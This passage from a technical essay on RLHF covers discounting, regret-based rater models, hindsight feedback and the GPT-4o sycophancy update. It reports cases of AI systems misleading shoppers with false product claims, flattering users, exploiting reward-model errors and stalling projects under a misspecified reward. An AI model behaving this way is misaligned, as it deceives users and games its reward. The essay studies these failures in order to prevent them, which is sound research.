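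Longer segments contain some information about γ. Suppose raters compare three turns of answers, worth 1 + γ + γ², with a successful question followed by two turns with a skilled student, worth 2γ + 2γ². They prefer the second segment with probability 0.44 if γ = 0.5 and 0.67 if γ = 0.9. The developer learns from such comparisons how the raters weigh later turns, which may differ from how the users weigh them.

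### Judging a reply by its regret

Knox and colleagues propose that people judge a segment by its regret instead. The regret of one reply is the difference between the best return available before it and the best return available after choosing it,

regret(s, a) = V\*(s) − Q\*(s, a)

where the stars mean that every later choice is the best possible. It is the advantage under the best policy with its sign reversed. A segment's regret is the sum over its turns, and the probability of preferring one segment to another is the logistic function of the difference, with lower regret preferred.

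At γ = 0.9 per turn, a tutor who asks an unskilled student questions gets a discounted return of 16.36. Giving one answer first reduces the return to 1 + 0.9 × 16.36 = 15.73. The question has a regret of 0 and the answer a regret of 0.64, so a regret rater prefers the question with probability 0.65. The same calculation for other discount factors gives the following probabilities of preferring the question.

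| γ per turn | Rater of immediate reward | Regret rater |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| 0.5 | 0.27 | 0.38 |
| 0.9 | 0.27 | 0.65 |
| 0.99 | 0.27 | 0.72 |

Knox and colleagues prove that unlimited comparisons by regret raters determine which policies are best, even if the developer doesn't know the raters' γ. Segments containing only best choices have a regret of 0 and all others have more, so the top-ranked segments show the best action in every state. The developer can't determine γ from the comparisons, however. A preference of 0.65 for the question could come from γ = 0.9 and the usual rewards, or from γ = 0 and a reward 0.64 higher for the question than for the answer. The same reply is best under both explanations, so the developer doesn't need to choose between them.

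There is some evidence that people judge this way. Knox and colleagues taught 50 people a delivery game on a 10 × 10 grid, in which each move of a van costs money, reaching the destination earns $50 and hitting a sheep loses $50, and then collected 1,812 comparisons of short routes. The regret model predicted the choices with an average loss of 0.57, compared with 0.62 for partial return and 0.69 for guessing. These losses correspond to assigning a probability of about 57%, 54% and 50% to the choice people made, so regret is the better model but leaves most of the variation unexplained. The players had also learned the rewards in dollars and practised the game, whereas people paid to compare chatbot replies have no such preparation.

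### What RLHF learns from regret raters

Knox and colleagues apply this to language models in their later paper. Standard RLHF uses the same procedure whichever way raters choose, but the meaning of the score it learns, g(s, a), depends on how they choose.

If raters respond to immediate reward, g approximates r, and choosing the reply with the highest r on every turn is equivalent to setting γ to 0 per turn, as described earlier. Knox and colleagues object that the developers of multi-turn chatbots never explain this choice. If raters respond to regret, g approximates the optimal advantage, A\*. By definition, the reply with the highest A\* in a given state leads to the best long-run return, so training on one reply at a time produces a far-sighted model, for whatever γ the raters had in mind.

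The developer's own γ has no effect in this case, even if they add up scores over many turns. The best reply in every state has an advantage of exactly 0 and every other reply has a negative one, so the highest possible total from any state is 0. The Bellman equation becomes

Q(s, a) = A\*(s, a) + γ × 0 = A\*(s, a)

If the raters in the tutoring example used γ = 0.9, the reward model would learn to score a question 0, an answer −0.64, and anything said to a skilled student 0. A tutor trained on these scores asks questions even if its developer sets γ to 0.5, a value at which answering would be better under the true rewards.

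Because of its drift penalty, RLHF does not simply pick the highest score. Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models*, derive the best policy for a discounted process with such a penalty:

π\*(a | s) = π_ref(a | s) exp((Q\*(s, a) − V\*(s))/β)

One-step RLHF with the score Q\* − V\* leads to the same policy if Q\* and V\* include the penalties on later turns, so the argument still holds with the penalty. No rater considers those later penalties, so for real raters the match can only be approximate.

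The experiments in the later Knox paper show what happens when a learning algorithm wrongly treats preferences based on regret as judgments of reward. Each experiment used 30 to 100 small gridworlds, and a program generated the preferences from exact regrets, so the results do not test whether raters judge by regret. Choosing the action with the highest learned score worked best. Running reinforcement learning with the score as the reward took extra training to reach a policy that was already available, although it was still faster than learning from the true reward.

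### What the argument asks of raters

To prefer the question for the right reason, a rater must predict how likely it is to work, what a skilled student will gain, and how a good tutor would carry on afterwards. The 2022 paper acknowledges that people will be worse at this in fields they know less about. Suppose a rater wrongly believes that guiding questions succeed one time in ten. At γ = 0.9, this rater values asking at 9.9 and answering at 10, so they slightly prefer the answer. The reward model learns this mistake, and training cannot correct it because the score does not separate what the rater wants from what they believe.

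Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, make this their main objection to the regret model. They propose scoring a segment by its bootstrapped return, the reward inside it plus the rater's own estimate of what will follow:

r₀ + r₁ + … + rₙ₋₁ + V(sₙ)

Mistaken beliefs then go into V, and r contains only what the rater wants. A chess fan may prefer any segment that captures the queen, but the learned r should reward only winning. Marklund and Van Roy prove that a reward function learned under this model ranks long-run futures as the rater would, even if V is wrong. The result also holds when raters choose by partial return, since V can be zero everywhere. The proof assumes that raters expect the effects of any segment to fade eventually. This assumption is reasonable for many chats but would fail for a student who keeps a skill forever and a tutor who only gives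 answers.

The regret model also assumes that raters picture the best possible continuation, but they may picture a different one. Kim and colleagues instead base regret on the policy that actually produces the rest of the text. If the tutor will give answers for the rest of the conversation, one question now is worth 0.9 × (½ × 20 + ½ × 10) = 13.5 and another answer is worth 10. A rater who expects this prefers the question with probability 0.97 instead of 0.65. Kim and colleagues report consistent gains from their method on mathematical reasoning and on datasets of human preferences, but these are only indirect evidence about what raters imagine.

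People who rate chatbot replies may not consider later turns at all. Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, suggest that models answer ambiguous requests too readily because raters who see only one reply prefer a complete but presumptuous answer over a clarifying question. They did not test raters directly, but labels based on simulated later turns improved their models' answers.

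Developers can influence how raters choose. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tested three ways to do this in a game like the delivery task. Showing people each segment's regret or partial return brought their choices close to the corresponding model, but this requires knowing the true reward. Training people to use one of the models also worked, and doesn't require knowing the true reward. Changing only the wording of the question had a weaker effect that was significant only in some settings. The effect of training disappeared when people had to apply it to a new task, possibly because the sessions were too tiring. This is discouraging for chatbots because almost every prompt is a new task.

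The same paper distinguishes the regret model from a similar one in which luck affects the rating. A regret rater gives a good question full marks even if the student fails to understand it. Another rater might judge how the student's prospects changed. With γ = 0.9, a successful question raises the student's value by 1.64, a failed one lowers it by 1.64, and an answer lowers it by 0.64. This rater prefers the question to the answer with probability 0.91 if the question succeeds and 0.27 if it fails. Instructions should therefore specify whether raters are judging the decision or its result.

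A developer can check whether raters are judging immediate reward or regret by giving them a few prompts for which the long-run effect of each reply is already known. In the tutoring example, raters would choose the question 27% of the time if they judged immediate reward and 65% of the time if they judged regret. If the raters choose independently, about 30 comparisons would usually be enough to tell which they are judging.

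### Adding up scores over several turns

Comparisons also don't determine the reward's zero point. If the developer adds a constant c to every reward, two segments of the same length gain the same amount, so the difference in the logistic formula doesn't change. In an endless process, every policy's return rises by c/(1−γ), so the ranking of policies stays the same.

When conversations can end, adding a positive constant to every turn's reward increases the return of longer conversations more. Suppose a model can solve the user's problem, which gives a reward of 1 and ends the conversation, or make small talk, which gives 0 and continues it. With γ = 0.9 per turn, the model should solve the problem immediately. If we add 0.5 to both rewards, solving the problem gives 1.5, but endless small talk gives a return of 0.5/(1 − 0.9) = 5, so the best policy is never to solve it. Any constant above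 1/9 has this effect. Raters would still prefer the solution with probability 0.73, so comparisons of these two replies cannot reveal that the constant was added. Standard RLHF avoids this failure because it doesn't add up rewards across turns, and a constant does not change which single reply scores highest.

Comparisons can determine the constant c if they include steps after the conversation ends. The developer extends a finished conversation with steps in the absorbing state and fixes their reward at zero. Raters might then compare two two-step segments, "solve the problem, then nothing" and "small talk, then solve the problem". Without a discount, the first is worth 1 + c and the second 1 + 2c. If raters are indifferent, c must be 0. If c were 0.5, they would be predicted to choose the longer conversation 62% of the time.

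Knox and colleagues tested this remedy in 30 gridworlds, with segments of three steps. Including absorbing steps greatly improved the algorithm's performance when it treated the learned score as a reward. When it chose the action with the highest score, absorbing steps made no noticeable difference, as expected. The remedy moved the best score in each state closer to 0, but not exactly to 0, and the remaining error could still bias the agent for or against ending the task. Without a discount, the agent would go round a loop of states forever if it could reach one with a positive total score, and would always end the task if every loop had a negative total. The two ways of using the score performed differently in 75 of 1,080 runs, and this behaviour explained 73 of them. A transcript never returns to an earlier state, but a conversation can have the same problem if some kind of turn, such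 as an exchange of compliments, scores above zero every time.

RLHF data leave more than a single constant undetermined, because raters compare replies to the same prompt. Adding a different constant to the reward for each prompt would not change any predicted choice. Over several turns, however, the model can gain reward by steering towards prompts with high constants, which can change the best policy even in an endless conversation.

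A particularly bad case is a score that includes the value of the current state. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, prove that reward learning can produce such a score when raters anticipate the future and the developer assumes that they don't. Suppose a user brings a coding assistant a new project after 100 idle turns on average. Each project takes one turn of work, with a reward of −1 to the user, and one turn to deliver, with a reward of +20. Finishing every project gives an average reward of (20 − 1)/102 ≈ 0.19 per turn. Raters like to see a project nearly done, so the learned reward for the working turn is +1 instead of −1. Under the learned reward, finishing every project averages (20 + 1)/102 ≈ 0.21 per turn, while staying at the nearly-done stage gives 1. An assistant that maximizes the learned reward therefore never delivers, and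 the user's true reward is −1 on every turn. Marklund and colleagues show that mixing even a little value into the reward causes this failure when the final reward is large enough and the wait for the next opportunity is long enough.

This problem comes from adding up scores that already include the value of future turns. A true advantage would not cause it, because it subtracts the value of the current state, so remaining in a promising position adds no reward. Choosing one reply at a time would not cause it either, since the reply that leads to the most valuable state is usually the right one. A developer who has a reward model from standard RLHF should therefore not raise γ above 0 per turn before finding out what its scores measure.

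### Comparing whole conversations

Partial return and regret agree when two conversations start from the same prompt, run to their end and involve no chance, because the difference in regret then equals the difference in total reward. With real users, the two can still differ because of luck, such as when a good tutor gets a difficult student. Even so, raters who compare complete conversations don't have to guess how they would continue, and they can decide for themselves how much the early and late turns matter.

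Shani, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning with Preference Human Feedback*, train models on such comparisons. Their main method also drops the assumption that each conversation has a score. Suppose students prefer a patient tutor to a quick one, a quick one to a funny one, and a funny one to a patient one, each by 60% to 40%. No scores for the three tutors can reproduce these preferences, because they form a circle. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) had already addressed this problem for single replies. Its method learns the probability that one reply beats another and looks for a Nash equilibrium, a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. In the tutoring example, choosing each tutor with equal probability is a Nash equilibrium.

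Shani and colleagues extend this to conversations with a fixed number of turns, H. They define Q(s, a) as the probability that a conversation continuing from reply a will be preferred to a separate one that the current policy conducts from the opening prompt, minus the expected drift penalties. Their algorithm, Multi-turn Preference Optimization (MTPO), then updates the policy in every state:

π_new(a | s) ∝ π_ref(a | s)^(βη) × π_old(a | s)^(1−βη) × exp(ηQ(s, a))

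where η is the size of the update. Replies that tend to lead to winning conversations become more likely, while the first factor pulls the policy back towards the starting model. They prove that the distance to the equilibrium shrinks in proportion to 1/t after t updates. The comparison comes at the end and there is no discount, so an early reply can get full credit for the outcome.

They tested the method on Education Dialogue, a simulated classroom. Google's Gemini Ultra wrote conversations in which a teacher explains a topic without knowing how the student prefers to learn. They used these conversations to train small T5 models to play the teacher and student. Gemini also chose the better of two conversations, and they trained the reward and preference models on its choices. For comparison, they trained single-turn RLHF on judgments of individual replies, telling the judge to consider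 each reply's effect on the whole conversation. The table shows how often Gemini preferred the first method in each pair, over 1,000 conversations. MTPO-τ is a variant of MTPO that mixes in some of the starting model.

| Comparison | 770 million parameters | 3 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-turn RLHF against single-turn RLHF | 55% | 82% |
| MTPO-τ against single-turn RLHF | 72% | at least 93% |
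| MTPO-τ against multi-turn RLHF | 71% | 86% |

The first row is the fairest test of comparing whole conversations, because both methods learn a reward. Comparing whole conversations helped the smaller model a little and the larger model a lot. In a second single-turn baseline, the judge chose between two replies after each had been continued to the end of the conversation. MTPO-τ still beat this baseline 63% of the time with the smaller model and a different judge. Shani and colleagues suggest that such labels go out of date because they depend on how the old policy would have continued the conversation. Labels from human raters who anticipate the rest of a conversation would go out of date for the same reason.

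These results are good evidence that the method can satisfy a judge of whole conversations, but they provide little evidence about how well it teaches. The judge's instructions listed clear explanations, enthusiasm and a student who feels free to ask questions, and explicitly excluded whether the student understood the topic. The same model also supplied both the training labels and the final verdicts. In a second task, a model sells cars and the reward is the price, so the measure of success does not depend on a judge's taste. MTPO averaged 57.1 on this task from preferences alone, close to the 58.4 of a method that had access to the prices.

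A single preference label for a whole conversation doesn't show which turn made the difference. *Multi-Step Alignment as Markov Games* (Wu, Viano and colleagues, 2025) therefore collects a preference at every turn. Two copies of the model hold separate conversations from the same prompt, and after each turn a judge compares the two transcripts so far. Each copy tries to maximise the sum of its win probabilities over all turns. A strong first reply stays in the transcript and can improve every later comparison, so early turns carry extra weight even without a discount factor.

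Wu and colleagues trained Mistral-7B, a small open model, and had GPT-4o mini rate its replies from 1 to 10 on a benchmark of multi-turn conversations. The better of their two algorithms raised the average from 6.22 to 6.78, while the best competing method reached 6.58. This gain probably didn't come from planning, because to save computation they estimated the value of a reply from the preference on the current turn alone, which amounts to γ = 0 per turn. When they also used the rest of the conversation, the model improved slightly faster at first but reached a similar final win rate.

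When Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues wrote, they knew of no wide use of multi-turn comparisons in training pipelines. The theory covers only conversations with a fixed maximum length, and Wu and colleagues leave the infinite-horizon case to future work. A companion chatbot that someone uses for years never produces a finished transcript to compare, so its developer would have to cut the conversation somewhere, and raters would again have to guess what comes after the cut.

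## Collecting feedback after the consequences are known

People who follow a chatbot's advice often find out only later whether it was good. A shopper finds out when the television arrives, and a student in the exam. If the developer asks for a rating at the end of the chat, the user has to predict these consequences, and the prediction depends partly on what the model wrote. Comparing whole conversations does not solve this, because the consequences come after the last message.

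### A rating as a forecast

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue in *RLHS* that RLHF therefore rewards a model for making users too optimistic. Suppose a shopper needs a television with 8K resolution, and none of the three on sale has it. A suitable television is worth 1 to the shopper, an unsuitable one −1, and leaving without a purchase 0. If the chatbot replies honestly, the shopper leaves. If it falsely lists 8K resolution among Option A's features, and the shopper is 95% sure that this is true, they expect to gain 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9. They buy Option A and end up with −1.

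At the end of the chat, the false reply seems better by 0.9, so under the logistic model of comparisons a rater prefers it with probability 0.71. After the television arrives, the false reply is worse by 1, and the probability falls to 0.27. Training on comparisons made at the end of the chat therefore makes false replies more common, even if nobody intended it. The model could also raise the forecast by finding a better product, but this shop doesn't have one.

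Raters who judge regret have the same weakness, since their mistaken beliefs also end up in the reward model. Here the model being trained can cause those beliefs.

### Foresight value and hindsight value

Liang and colleagues divide the process into a chat, which ends at time k, and a period in which the user acts on what they have learned. A step in this second period is one action by the user, such as buying or returning a product, and not a token or a turn. The user's utility over N further steps is

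U = Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ; θ), summed from t = k to t = k+N

where sₜ is the state of the world, aₜ is the user's action and θ stands for the user's preferences, which the model does not know. The user cannot observe the state directly. They have an internal state z, which includes their beliefs and determines how they act. Let EU(s, z) be the expected utility when the world is in state s and the user's internal state is z. There are then two ways to value a chat:

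Foresight value = E[EU(s, z)], with s drawn from the user's belief b(s | z)

Hindsight value = E[EU(s, z)], with s drawn from a world model P_W(s)

The world model is a separate predictor of what the world is like and what will happen in it. Both formulas correctly let z affect the user's actions, since a shopper who believes a false claim will buy the wrong television. The formulas differ only in where s comes from. In the example, the shopper believes with probability 0.95 that Option A has 8K resolution, while an accurate world model gives a probability of 0. The false reply therefore has a foresight value of 0.9 and a hindsight value of −1.

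The chatbot's reply can change b, but it cannot change P_W if the developer leaves the chat out of the world model's input. Liang and colleagues are mostly right to conclude that even an inaccurate world model removes the incentive to mislead, but a fixed error in the model can still distort training. If the world model wrongly treats all refurbished televisions as reliable, the chatbot earns higher scores by steering shoppers towards them. However, the chatbot cannot increase that error, whereas it can make a shopper's forecast as optimistic as the shopper will believe.

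Their method, Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation (RLHS), changes only how the developer collects feedback:

1. A real or simulated user talks to the chatbot and makes a decision.
2. The world model simulates the outcome of that decision.
3. The rater sees the outcome as well as the chat, and compares the whole experience with another one.
4. The developer trains the chatbot on these comparisons with an ordinary algorithm such as PPO or DPO.

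The rater gets limited information about the outcome with partial hindsight, such as whether the purchased product has the required feature, and complete information with oracle hindsight.

### What N steps of hindsight can miss

A rater who sees N steps of consequences misses everything after them. If we count time from the end of the chat, the rewards the rater sees have weights 1, γ, …, γᴺ. Suppose every reward is between r_min and r_max. At any later step, the rewards that follow two different replies can differ by at most r_max − r_min, so the part of the difference that the rater misses is at most

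(γᴺ⁺¹ + γᴺ⁺² + …)(r_max − r_min) = γᴺ⁺¹(r_max − r_min)/(1−γ)

In the tutoring example, rewards range from 0 to 2 and each step is one turn. The last column of the table shows how far ahead, on average, a tutor who always asks guiding questions is of one who always gives answers, when the rater adds up only the rewards they have seen, discounted at γ = 0.9.

| Steps of hindsight, N | Bound at γ = 0.9 | Bound at γ = 0.99 | Visible lead of the questioning tutor |
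|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18 | 198 | −1 |
| 4 | 11.8 | 190 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 6.3 | 179 | 3.2 |
| 20 | 2.2 | 162 | 5.3 |
| 50 | 0.09 | 120 | 6.3 |

The questioning tutor's full lead is 6.4, but it is not ahead until N = 4. At N = 10 the visible lead is smaller than the bound, so a rater who knew nothing else about the process could not rule out a later reversal. At N = 20 the visible lead is larger than the bound, so the ranking can no longer change.

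The bound is a worst case. From N = 10 onwards, the amount the rater misses is about half the bound, because a skilled student earns only 1 more per turn than a student who is given answers, while the bound allows for a difference of 2.

Liang and colleagues also apply the bound to the logistic model. Applying the logistic function to the visible difference minus the bound, and to the visible difference plus the bound, gives the lower and upper limits on the probability that a rater with unlimited hindsight prefers one experience to the other. For a visible lead of 5.3 at N = 20, the range is 0.96 to nearly 1. For a lead of 3.2 at N = 10, it is 0.05 to nearly 1, which guarantees very little.

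Standard RLHF can be treated as the case N = 0, in which raters have to forecast any future consequences they consider. If a rater sees N steps and forecasts the rest, the same bound limits how much a misleading reply can gain by making the forecast more favourable. At γ = 0.9, ten steps of hindsight reduce that limit from 18 to 6.3. At γ = 0.99, they reduce it only from 198 to 179, and getting it below 0.1 would take about 760 steps. A developer who cares about benefits that appear slowly therefore needs a very long simulation or a good reason to think that the consequences fade sooner.

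### Tests in a simulated shop

The main experiments take place in an online shop with ten kinds of product. The chatbot sees the prices of three options and eight features of each, some marked as unspecified. The customer needs a particular feature and has to ask about it. Two small open models from Meta, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, served as the chatbot, and the much larger Llama-3.1-70B served as the customer, the rater and the world model. Liang and colleagues collected 10,000 comparisons for training and tested the results on 1,200 new scenarios.

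True utility is 0 for a customer who buys nothing and −1 for one who buys a product without the required feature. Otherwise, it is the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid. For example, a customer who pays $1,860 when the cheapest suitable television costs $1,438 has a utility of 0.77. The table shows the averages for Llama-2-7B, with satisfaction ratings rescaled to run from −1 to 1.

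| Training | Satisfaction rating | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, immediate feedback | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO, partial hindsight | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| PPO, partial hindsight with a small world model | 0.49 | 0.12 |
| DPO, immediate feedback | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO, partial hindsight | 0.35 | 0.18 |

With PPO and immediate feedback, customers were almost perfectly satisfied, with a rating of 0.97, but their average utility was −0.71, so on average they would have been better off buying nothing. Since the lowest possible utility is −1, at least 71% of them bought a product without the feature they needed. Partial hindsight raised the average utility to 0.18 but lowered the rating to 0.41, so a developer who chose between the two models by their ratings would have kept the worse one.

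Immediate feedback did more damage with PPO than with DPO, probably because PPO has more chances to find replies that exploit the raters' optimism. PPO keeps generating new replies and reinforcing those that score well, while DPO learns from a fixed set of comparisons.

The small world model was Llama-2-7B itself, which simulates outcomes less accurately than the 70-billion-parameter model, but utility was still positive, at 0.12. This supports the argument that the simulation doesn't have to be very accurate, at least when the outcome is as simple as whether a product has a feature. Immediate feedback also raised satisfaction and lowered utility when the training was on restaurant recommendations and on advice about online courses.

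The training also affected performance on tasks other than shopping. On the hallucination tests in TrustLLM, a benchmark of trustworthiness, the original Llama-3-8B had an average accuracy of 0.44. Training in the shop with immediate feedback reduced it to 0.43, and training with hindsight feedback raised it to 0.50.

Hindsight removes the incentive to mislead only about facts that the rater eventually learns. In one scenario, a customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. Option A had them for $950 and Option B had them for $770, but the chatbot trained with partial hindsight presented Option A as the only suitable choice. The customer bought Option A, which met the requirement. Partial hindsight includes nothing about the options a customer didn't buy, so the rater had no way to discover that the customer had overpaid by $180.

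### The study with 200 people

Liang and colleagues then tested two versions of Llama-3-8B on 200 people, with half using each version. Both versions were trained with DPO, one using immediate feedback and the other using partial hindsight. Each participant received a shopping requirement, asked the chatbot about features and prices, decided whether to buy, and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement. All participants gave a second rating, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the product.

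| | Immediate feedback | Partial hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

(The regret rate here reflects how often people regretted their decision, and has nothing to do with the regret model of how raters compare replies.)

Participants rated the two chatbots about equally before the outcome, so the large fall in simulated ratings did not recur with real people. Their second ratings, given after the outcome, differed clearly between the chatbots. Even the first rating was significantly correlated with true utility for the chatbot trained with hindsight, but not for the other chatbot. An immediate rating can therefore be a reasonable measure of quality until a developer trains a model to maximise it.

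The experiments vary when the rater gives feedback, and they are good evidence that this timing matters. They are weaker evidence about long-term benefit, because each outcome follows from a single purchase. With one outcome at a fixed delay, γ scales the value of both options equally and cannot change which is better, so the experiments don't test any choice of γ. The participants were also shopping to meet an assigned requirement, not for themselves.

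The training outcomes were simulated too. Liang and colleagues compared the simulated customer with 30 participants in each of ten scenarios. It preferred the same shop as the majority every time, and its actions matched people's 95% of the time. Ten scenarios are few, and it is much easier to predict whether a shopper will be annoyed about a missing feature than whether a student will remember algebra months later. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that processes with many stages may need a simulation that adapts as events unfold.

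### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

An update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, shows how relying on short-term feedback can go wrong in a deployed product. OpenAI released the update on 24 and 25 April 2025. It made the model noticeably more sycophantic, so that it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. The model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had decided that the behaviour was unacceptable. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day.

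OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a training update that added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. User ratings can favour agreeable replies, so the new reward probably made the problem worse.

The checks before release relied on similar evidence. OpenAI gave the update to a small number of users and compared their ratings, preferences and usage with those of other users. The results looked good, as did most of the automated tests, though none of those tests measured sycophancy specifically. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour seemed slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because users appeared to like it. A test that measures immediate approval is unlikely to detect the harm from training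 on it.

An earlier statement, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, admitted that the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and promised to give much more weight to long-term satisfaction, but did not explain how OpenAI would measure it. The episode fits the theory of foresight value well, but it isn't a clean test because the update combined several changes, including some to the model's memory of users, and OpenAI published no experiment that isolated the effect of the ratings. The company called its explanation an early assessment.

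### Late feedback from real users

Asking users again later would make a simulation unnecessary, but it works only if they have discovered the consequences by then. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for conversations with Anthropic's Claude that could distort users' beliefs, value judgments or actions. In a sample of more than 500,000 user-rated conversations, those with this potential received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average.

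Ratings differed when the conversation also contained signs of actual harm. If users had acted against their own values, for example by sending a message that the model had drafted and then regretting it, approval was well below average. If they had adopted a false belief, approval was still above average, presumably because they did not know it was false. The data are observational, so they cannot show how the same users would have rated a different reply. They still suggest that a late rating corrects for bad advice only when the user can recognise it as bad. In the shopping study, the researchers told buyers whether the product was suitable, but nobody tells a user who has come to believe in a conspiracy theory that it is false.

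*Learning through Discernment* (2026), which studies small models that learn from their users while in service, similarly concludes from its results that a user's verdict should be trusted only if the user can check the outcome. It suggests also learning from actions, such as returning a product or cancelling a booking. Actions avoid the problem of politeness that Young and colleagues noticed in telephone callers, because a customer who gives up politely still doesn't buy anything. But actions are biased evidence too, and the paper leaves open whether learning from them would work over a long period.

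Some consequences are invisible even to a careful user. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 1,364 people to a chatbot that affirmed their views, one that stayed neutral, one that challenged them, or no chatbot. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations with it over three weeks about personal matters, such as whether to end a friendship.

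Participants consistently rated the sycophantic chatbot as more helpful and understanding than the others. Yet those who used it reported less satisfaction with their real-world social interactions than the neutral group did (5.51 versus 5.70 on a seven-point scale). Satisfaction is a real delayed outcome, but the difference is small and the measure was exploratory. The study detected no effect on how much time people spent with others.

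Nobody in the sycophantic group could have reported this effect in a follow-up survey, because none of them knew how satisfied they would have been with the neutral chatbot. The researchers could detect it only by comparing randomly assigned groups. By the standard sample-size formula, a study needs about 400 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of this size. That is practical for comparing two versions of a chatbot but not for scoring individual replies.

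### The cost of waiting

Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, propose that chatbot developers offer an optional mode aimed at long-term well-being. Users who choose it could agree to answer questions days or weeks after a conversation. Developers would first use the answers for evaluation, and would train on them only after validating them. The researchers acknowledge that such answers are noisy, sparse and privacy-sensitive, but argue that the usual alternatives, such as engagement and retention, also affect people's lives in the long run and receive less scrutiny.

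Missing answers could bias the results badly. Suppose half of all users benefit from some advice, and 40% of those who benefit answer the follow-up, compared with 10% of the rest. Then 80% of the answers would come from users who benefited, so the advice would appear to help 80% of users instead of 50%. Records of returned products don't have this problem, because they cover every buyer, whether or not they answer questions.

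Delayed feedback also describes an older model. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) reports on 15 successive versions of a social chatbot that its developers trained to increase engagement. In one test, they trained the same model separately on recent conversations with its latest version and on conversations with earlier versions. Training on the recent conversations increased the depth of users' engagement by 10.6% relative to training on the older ones. Feedback that takes a month to arrive would have a similar disadvantage if the developer releases a new version every few weeks.

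A slower measurement can still help check a faster one. The developers of that chatbot scored replies with a reward model during training, then compared versions by how much people used them over a week. On conversations from real users, the reward model scored the twelfth version's replies above its predecessor's 70.7% of the time, well above the usual 50% to 65%, but engagement depth fell by 2.9%. The developers concluded that training had exploited errors in the reward model, and they have since treated win rates above 65% as a warning. A week of engagement is still a poor measure of benefit. When Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 other people try all three kinds of chatbot, 54.6% wanted to continue with the sycophantic one.

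Anderson and colleagues also suggest training a value model to predict a conversation's outcome from its first part. The developer would then need delayed answers from only some users and could score every other conversation immediately. However, this prediction is again based on what the chatbot wrote, so a chatbot trained to raise it could learn to produce conversations that merely resemble those with good outcomes. The developer would therefore have to keep collecting real outcomes and retraining the value model on them.

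## Discounting tokens within a single reply

The training algorithm turns the score for a reply into an update for every token. Nearly all training code does this with γ = 1 per token. A lower value would leave the next turn with almost no weight. γ also matters when there is no next turn, and a few researchers have lowered it to make models reason more briefly before they answer.

### When the reward comes on the last token

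If a reply has T tokens and only the last one earns a reward R, the return from token t is

Gₜ = γ^(T−t) R

At γ = 1, every token has a return of R. At γ = 0.99, the last token of a 300-token reply has a return of R, but the first has about 0.05R.

If a reply of T tokens receives its reward R at the end, discounting each token by γ makes the return from the first token γ^(T−1)R. When R is positive, a short reply is therefore worth more than a long one with the same score. Yang and colleagues suggest that developers could use this to control length without adding a separate penalty. Discounting also gives early tokens less credit than late ones for the same result, which is a problem if the crucial step came early.

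Only the preference for short replies belongs to the discounted objective. The exact gradient multiplies the update for token t by γ^(t−1), and

γ^(t−1) × γ^(T−t) R = γ^(T−1) R

which is the same for every token. Most code omits the factor γ^(t−1), as Zhang, Laroche and colleagues noted, so training changes the early tokens too little. A developer who wants shorter replies can avoid this by multiplying the score by γ^(T−1) once and then training with γ = 1.

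In the extreme case of γ = 0, with the usual code, the score affects only the last token, and every earlier token has a return of zero apart from its own drift penalty. Training therefore doesn't change how the model writes those earlier tokens. The last token normally ends the reply, so the model can learn only when to stop from the score. Stopping has a Q-value equal to the score and continuing has a Q-value of 0, so the best policy is to stop as soon as the text would get a positive score, even if a longer reply would score higher. By contrast, γ = 0 per turn describes standard RLHF and still trains the whole reply.

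### The difference between γ and λ

PPO usually estimates advantages with GAE, which has a second parameter, λ, also between 0 and 1. GAE starts from the critic's prediction error at each token,

δₜ = rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)

and adds up the errors from that token onwards:

Aₜ = δₜ + γλδₜ₊₁ + (γλ)²δₜ₊₂ + …

*What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* (Yuan, Yue and colleagues, 2025) describes γ = 1 and λ = 0.95 as common practice in RLHF. With these settings, a prediction error 300 tokens ahead has a weight of 0.95³⁰⁰, or about 2 in 10 million. The objective is still undiscounted, because γ = 1 and the small weight comes only from λ.

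Both can be true because of the critic. Suppose a model working on a maths problem finds the right method 300 tokens before the end of its reply, which raises its chance of a correct answer from 0.5 to 0.9. If the critic is accurate, its prediction rises by 0.4 on that token, and this error of 0.4 counts in full whatever λ is. Later errors average out to zero, so giving them little weight mainly removes noise. By contrast, if γ were lowered to 0.95, even a perfect critic would give the right method almost no value, because the reward is 300 steps away.

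λ matters a great deal when the critic is inaccurate. Suppose the critic's prediction stays at 0.5 until the end, when the answer turns out to be correct. The whole error of 0.5 then occurs 300 tokens after the token that deserved the credit, and adds only about 0.0000001 to that token's advantage. With λ = 1, the sum equals R − V(sₜ), so that token gets an advantage of 0.5, but so does every other token at which the critic predicted 0.5, including any that made no difference.

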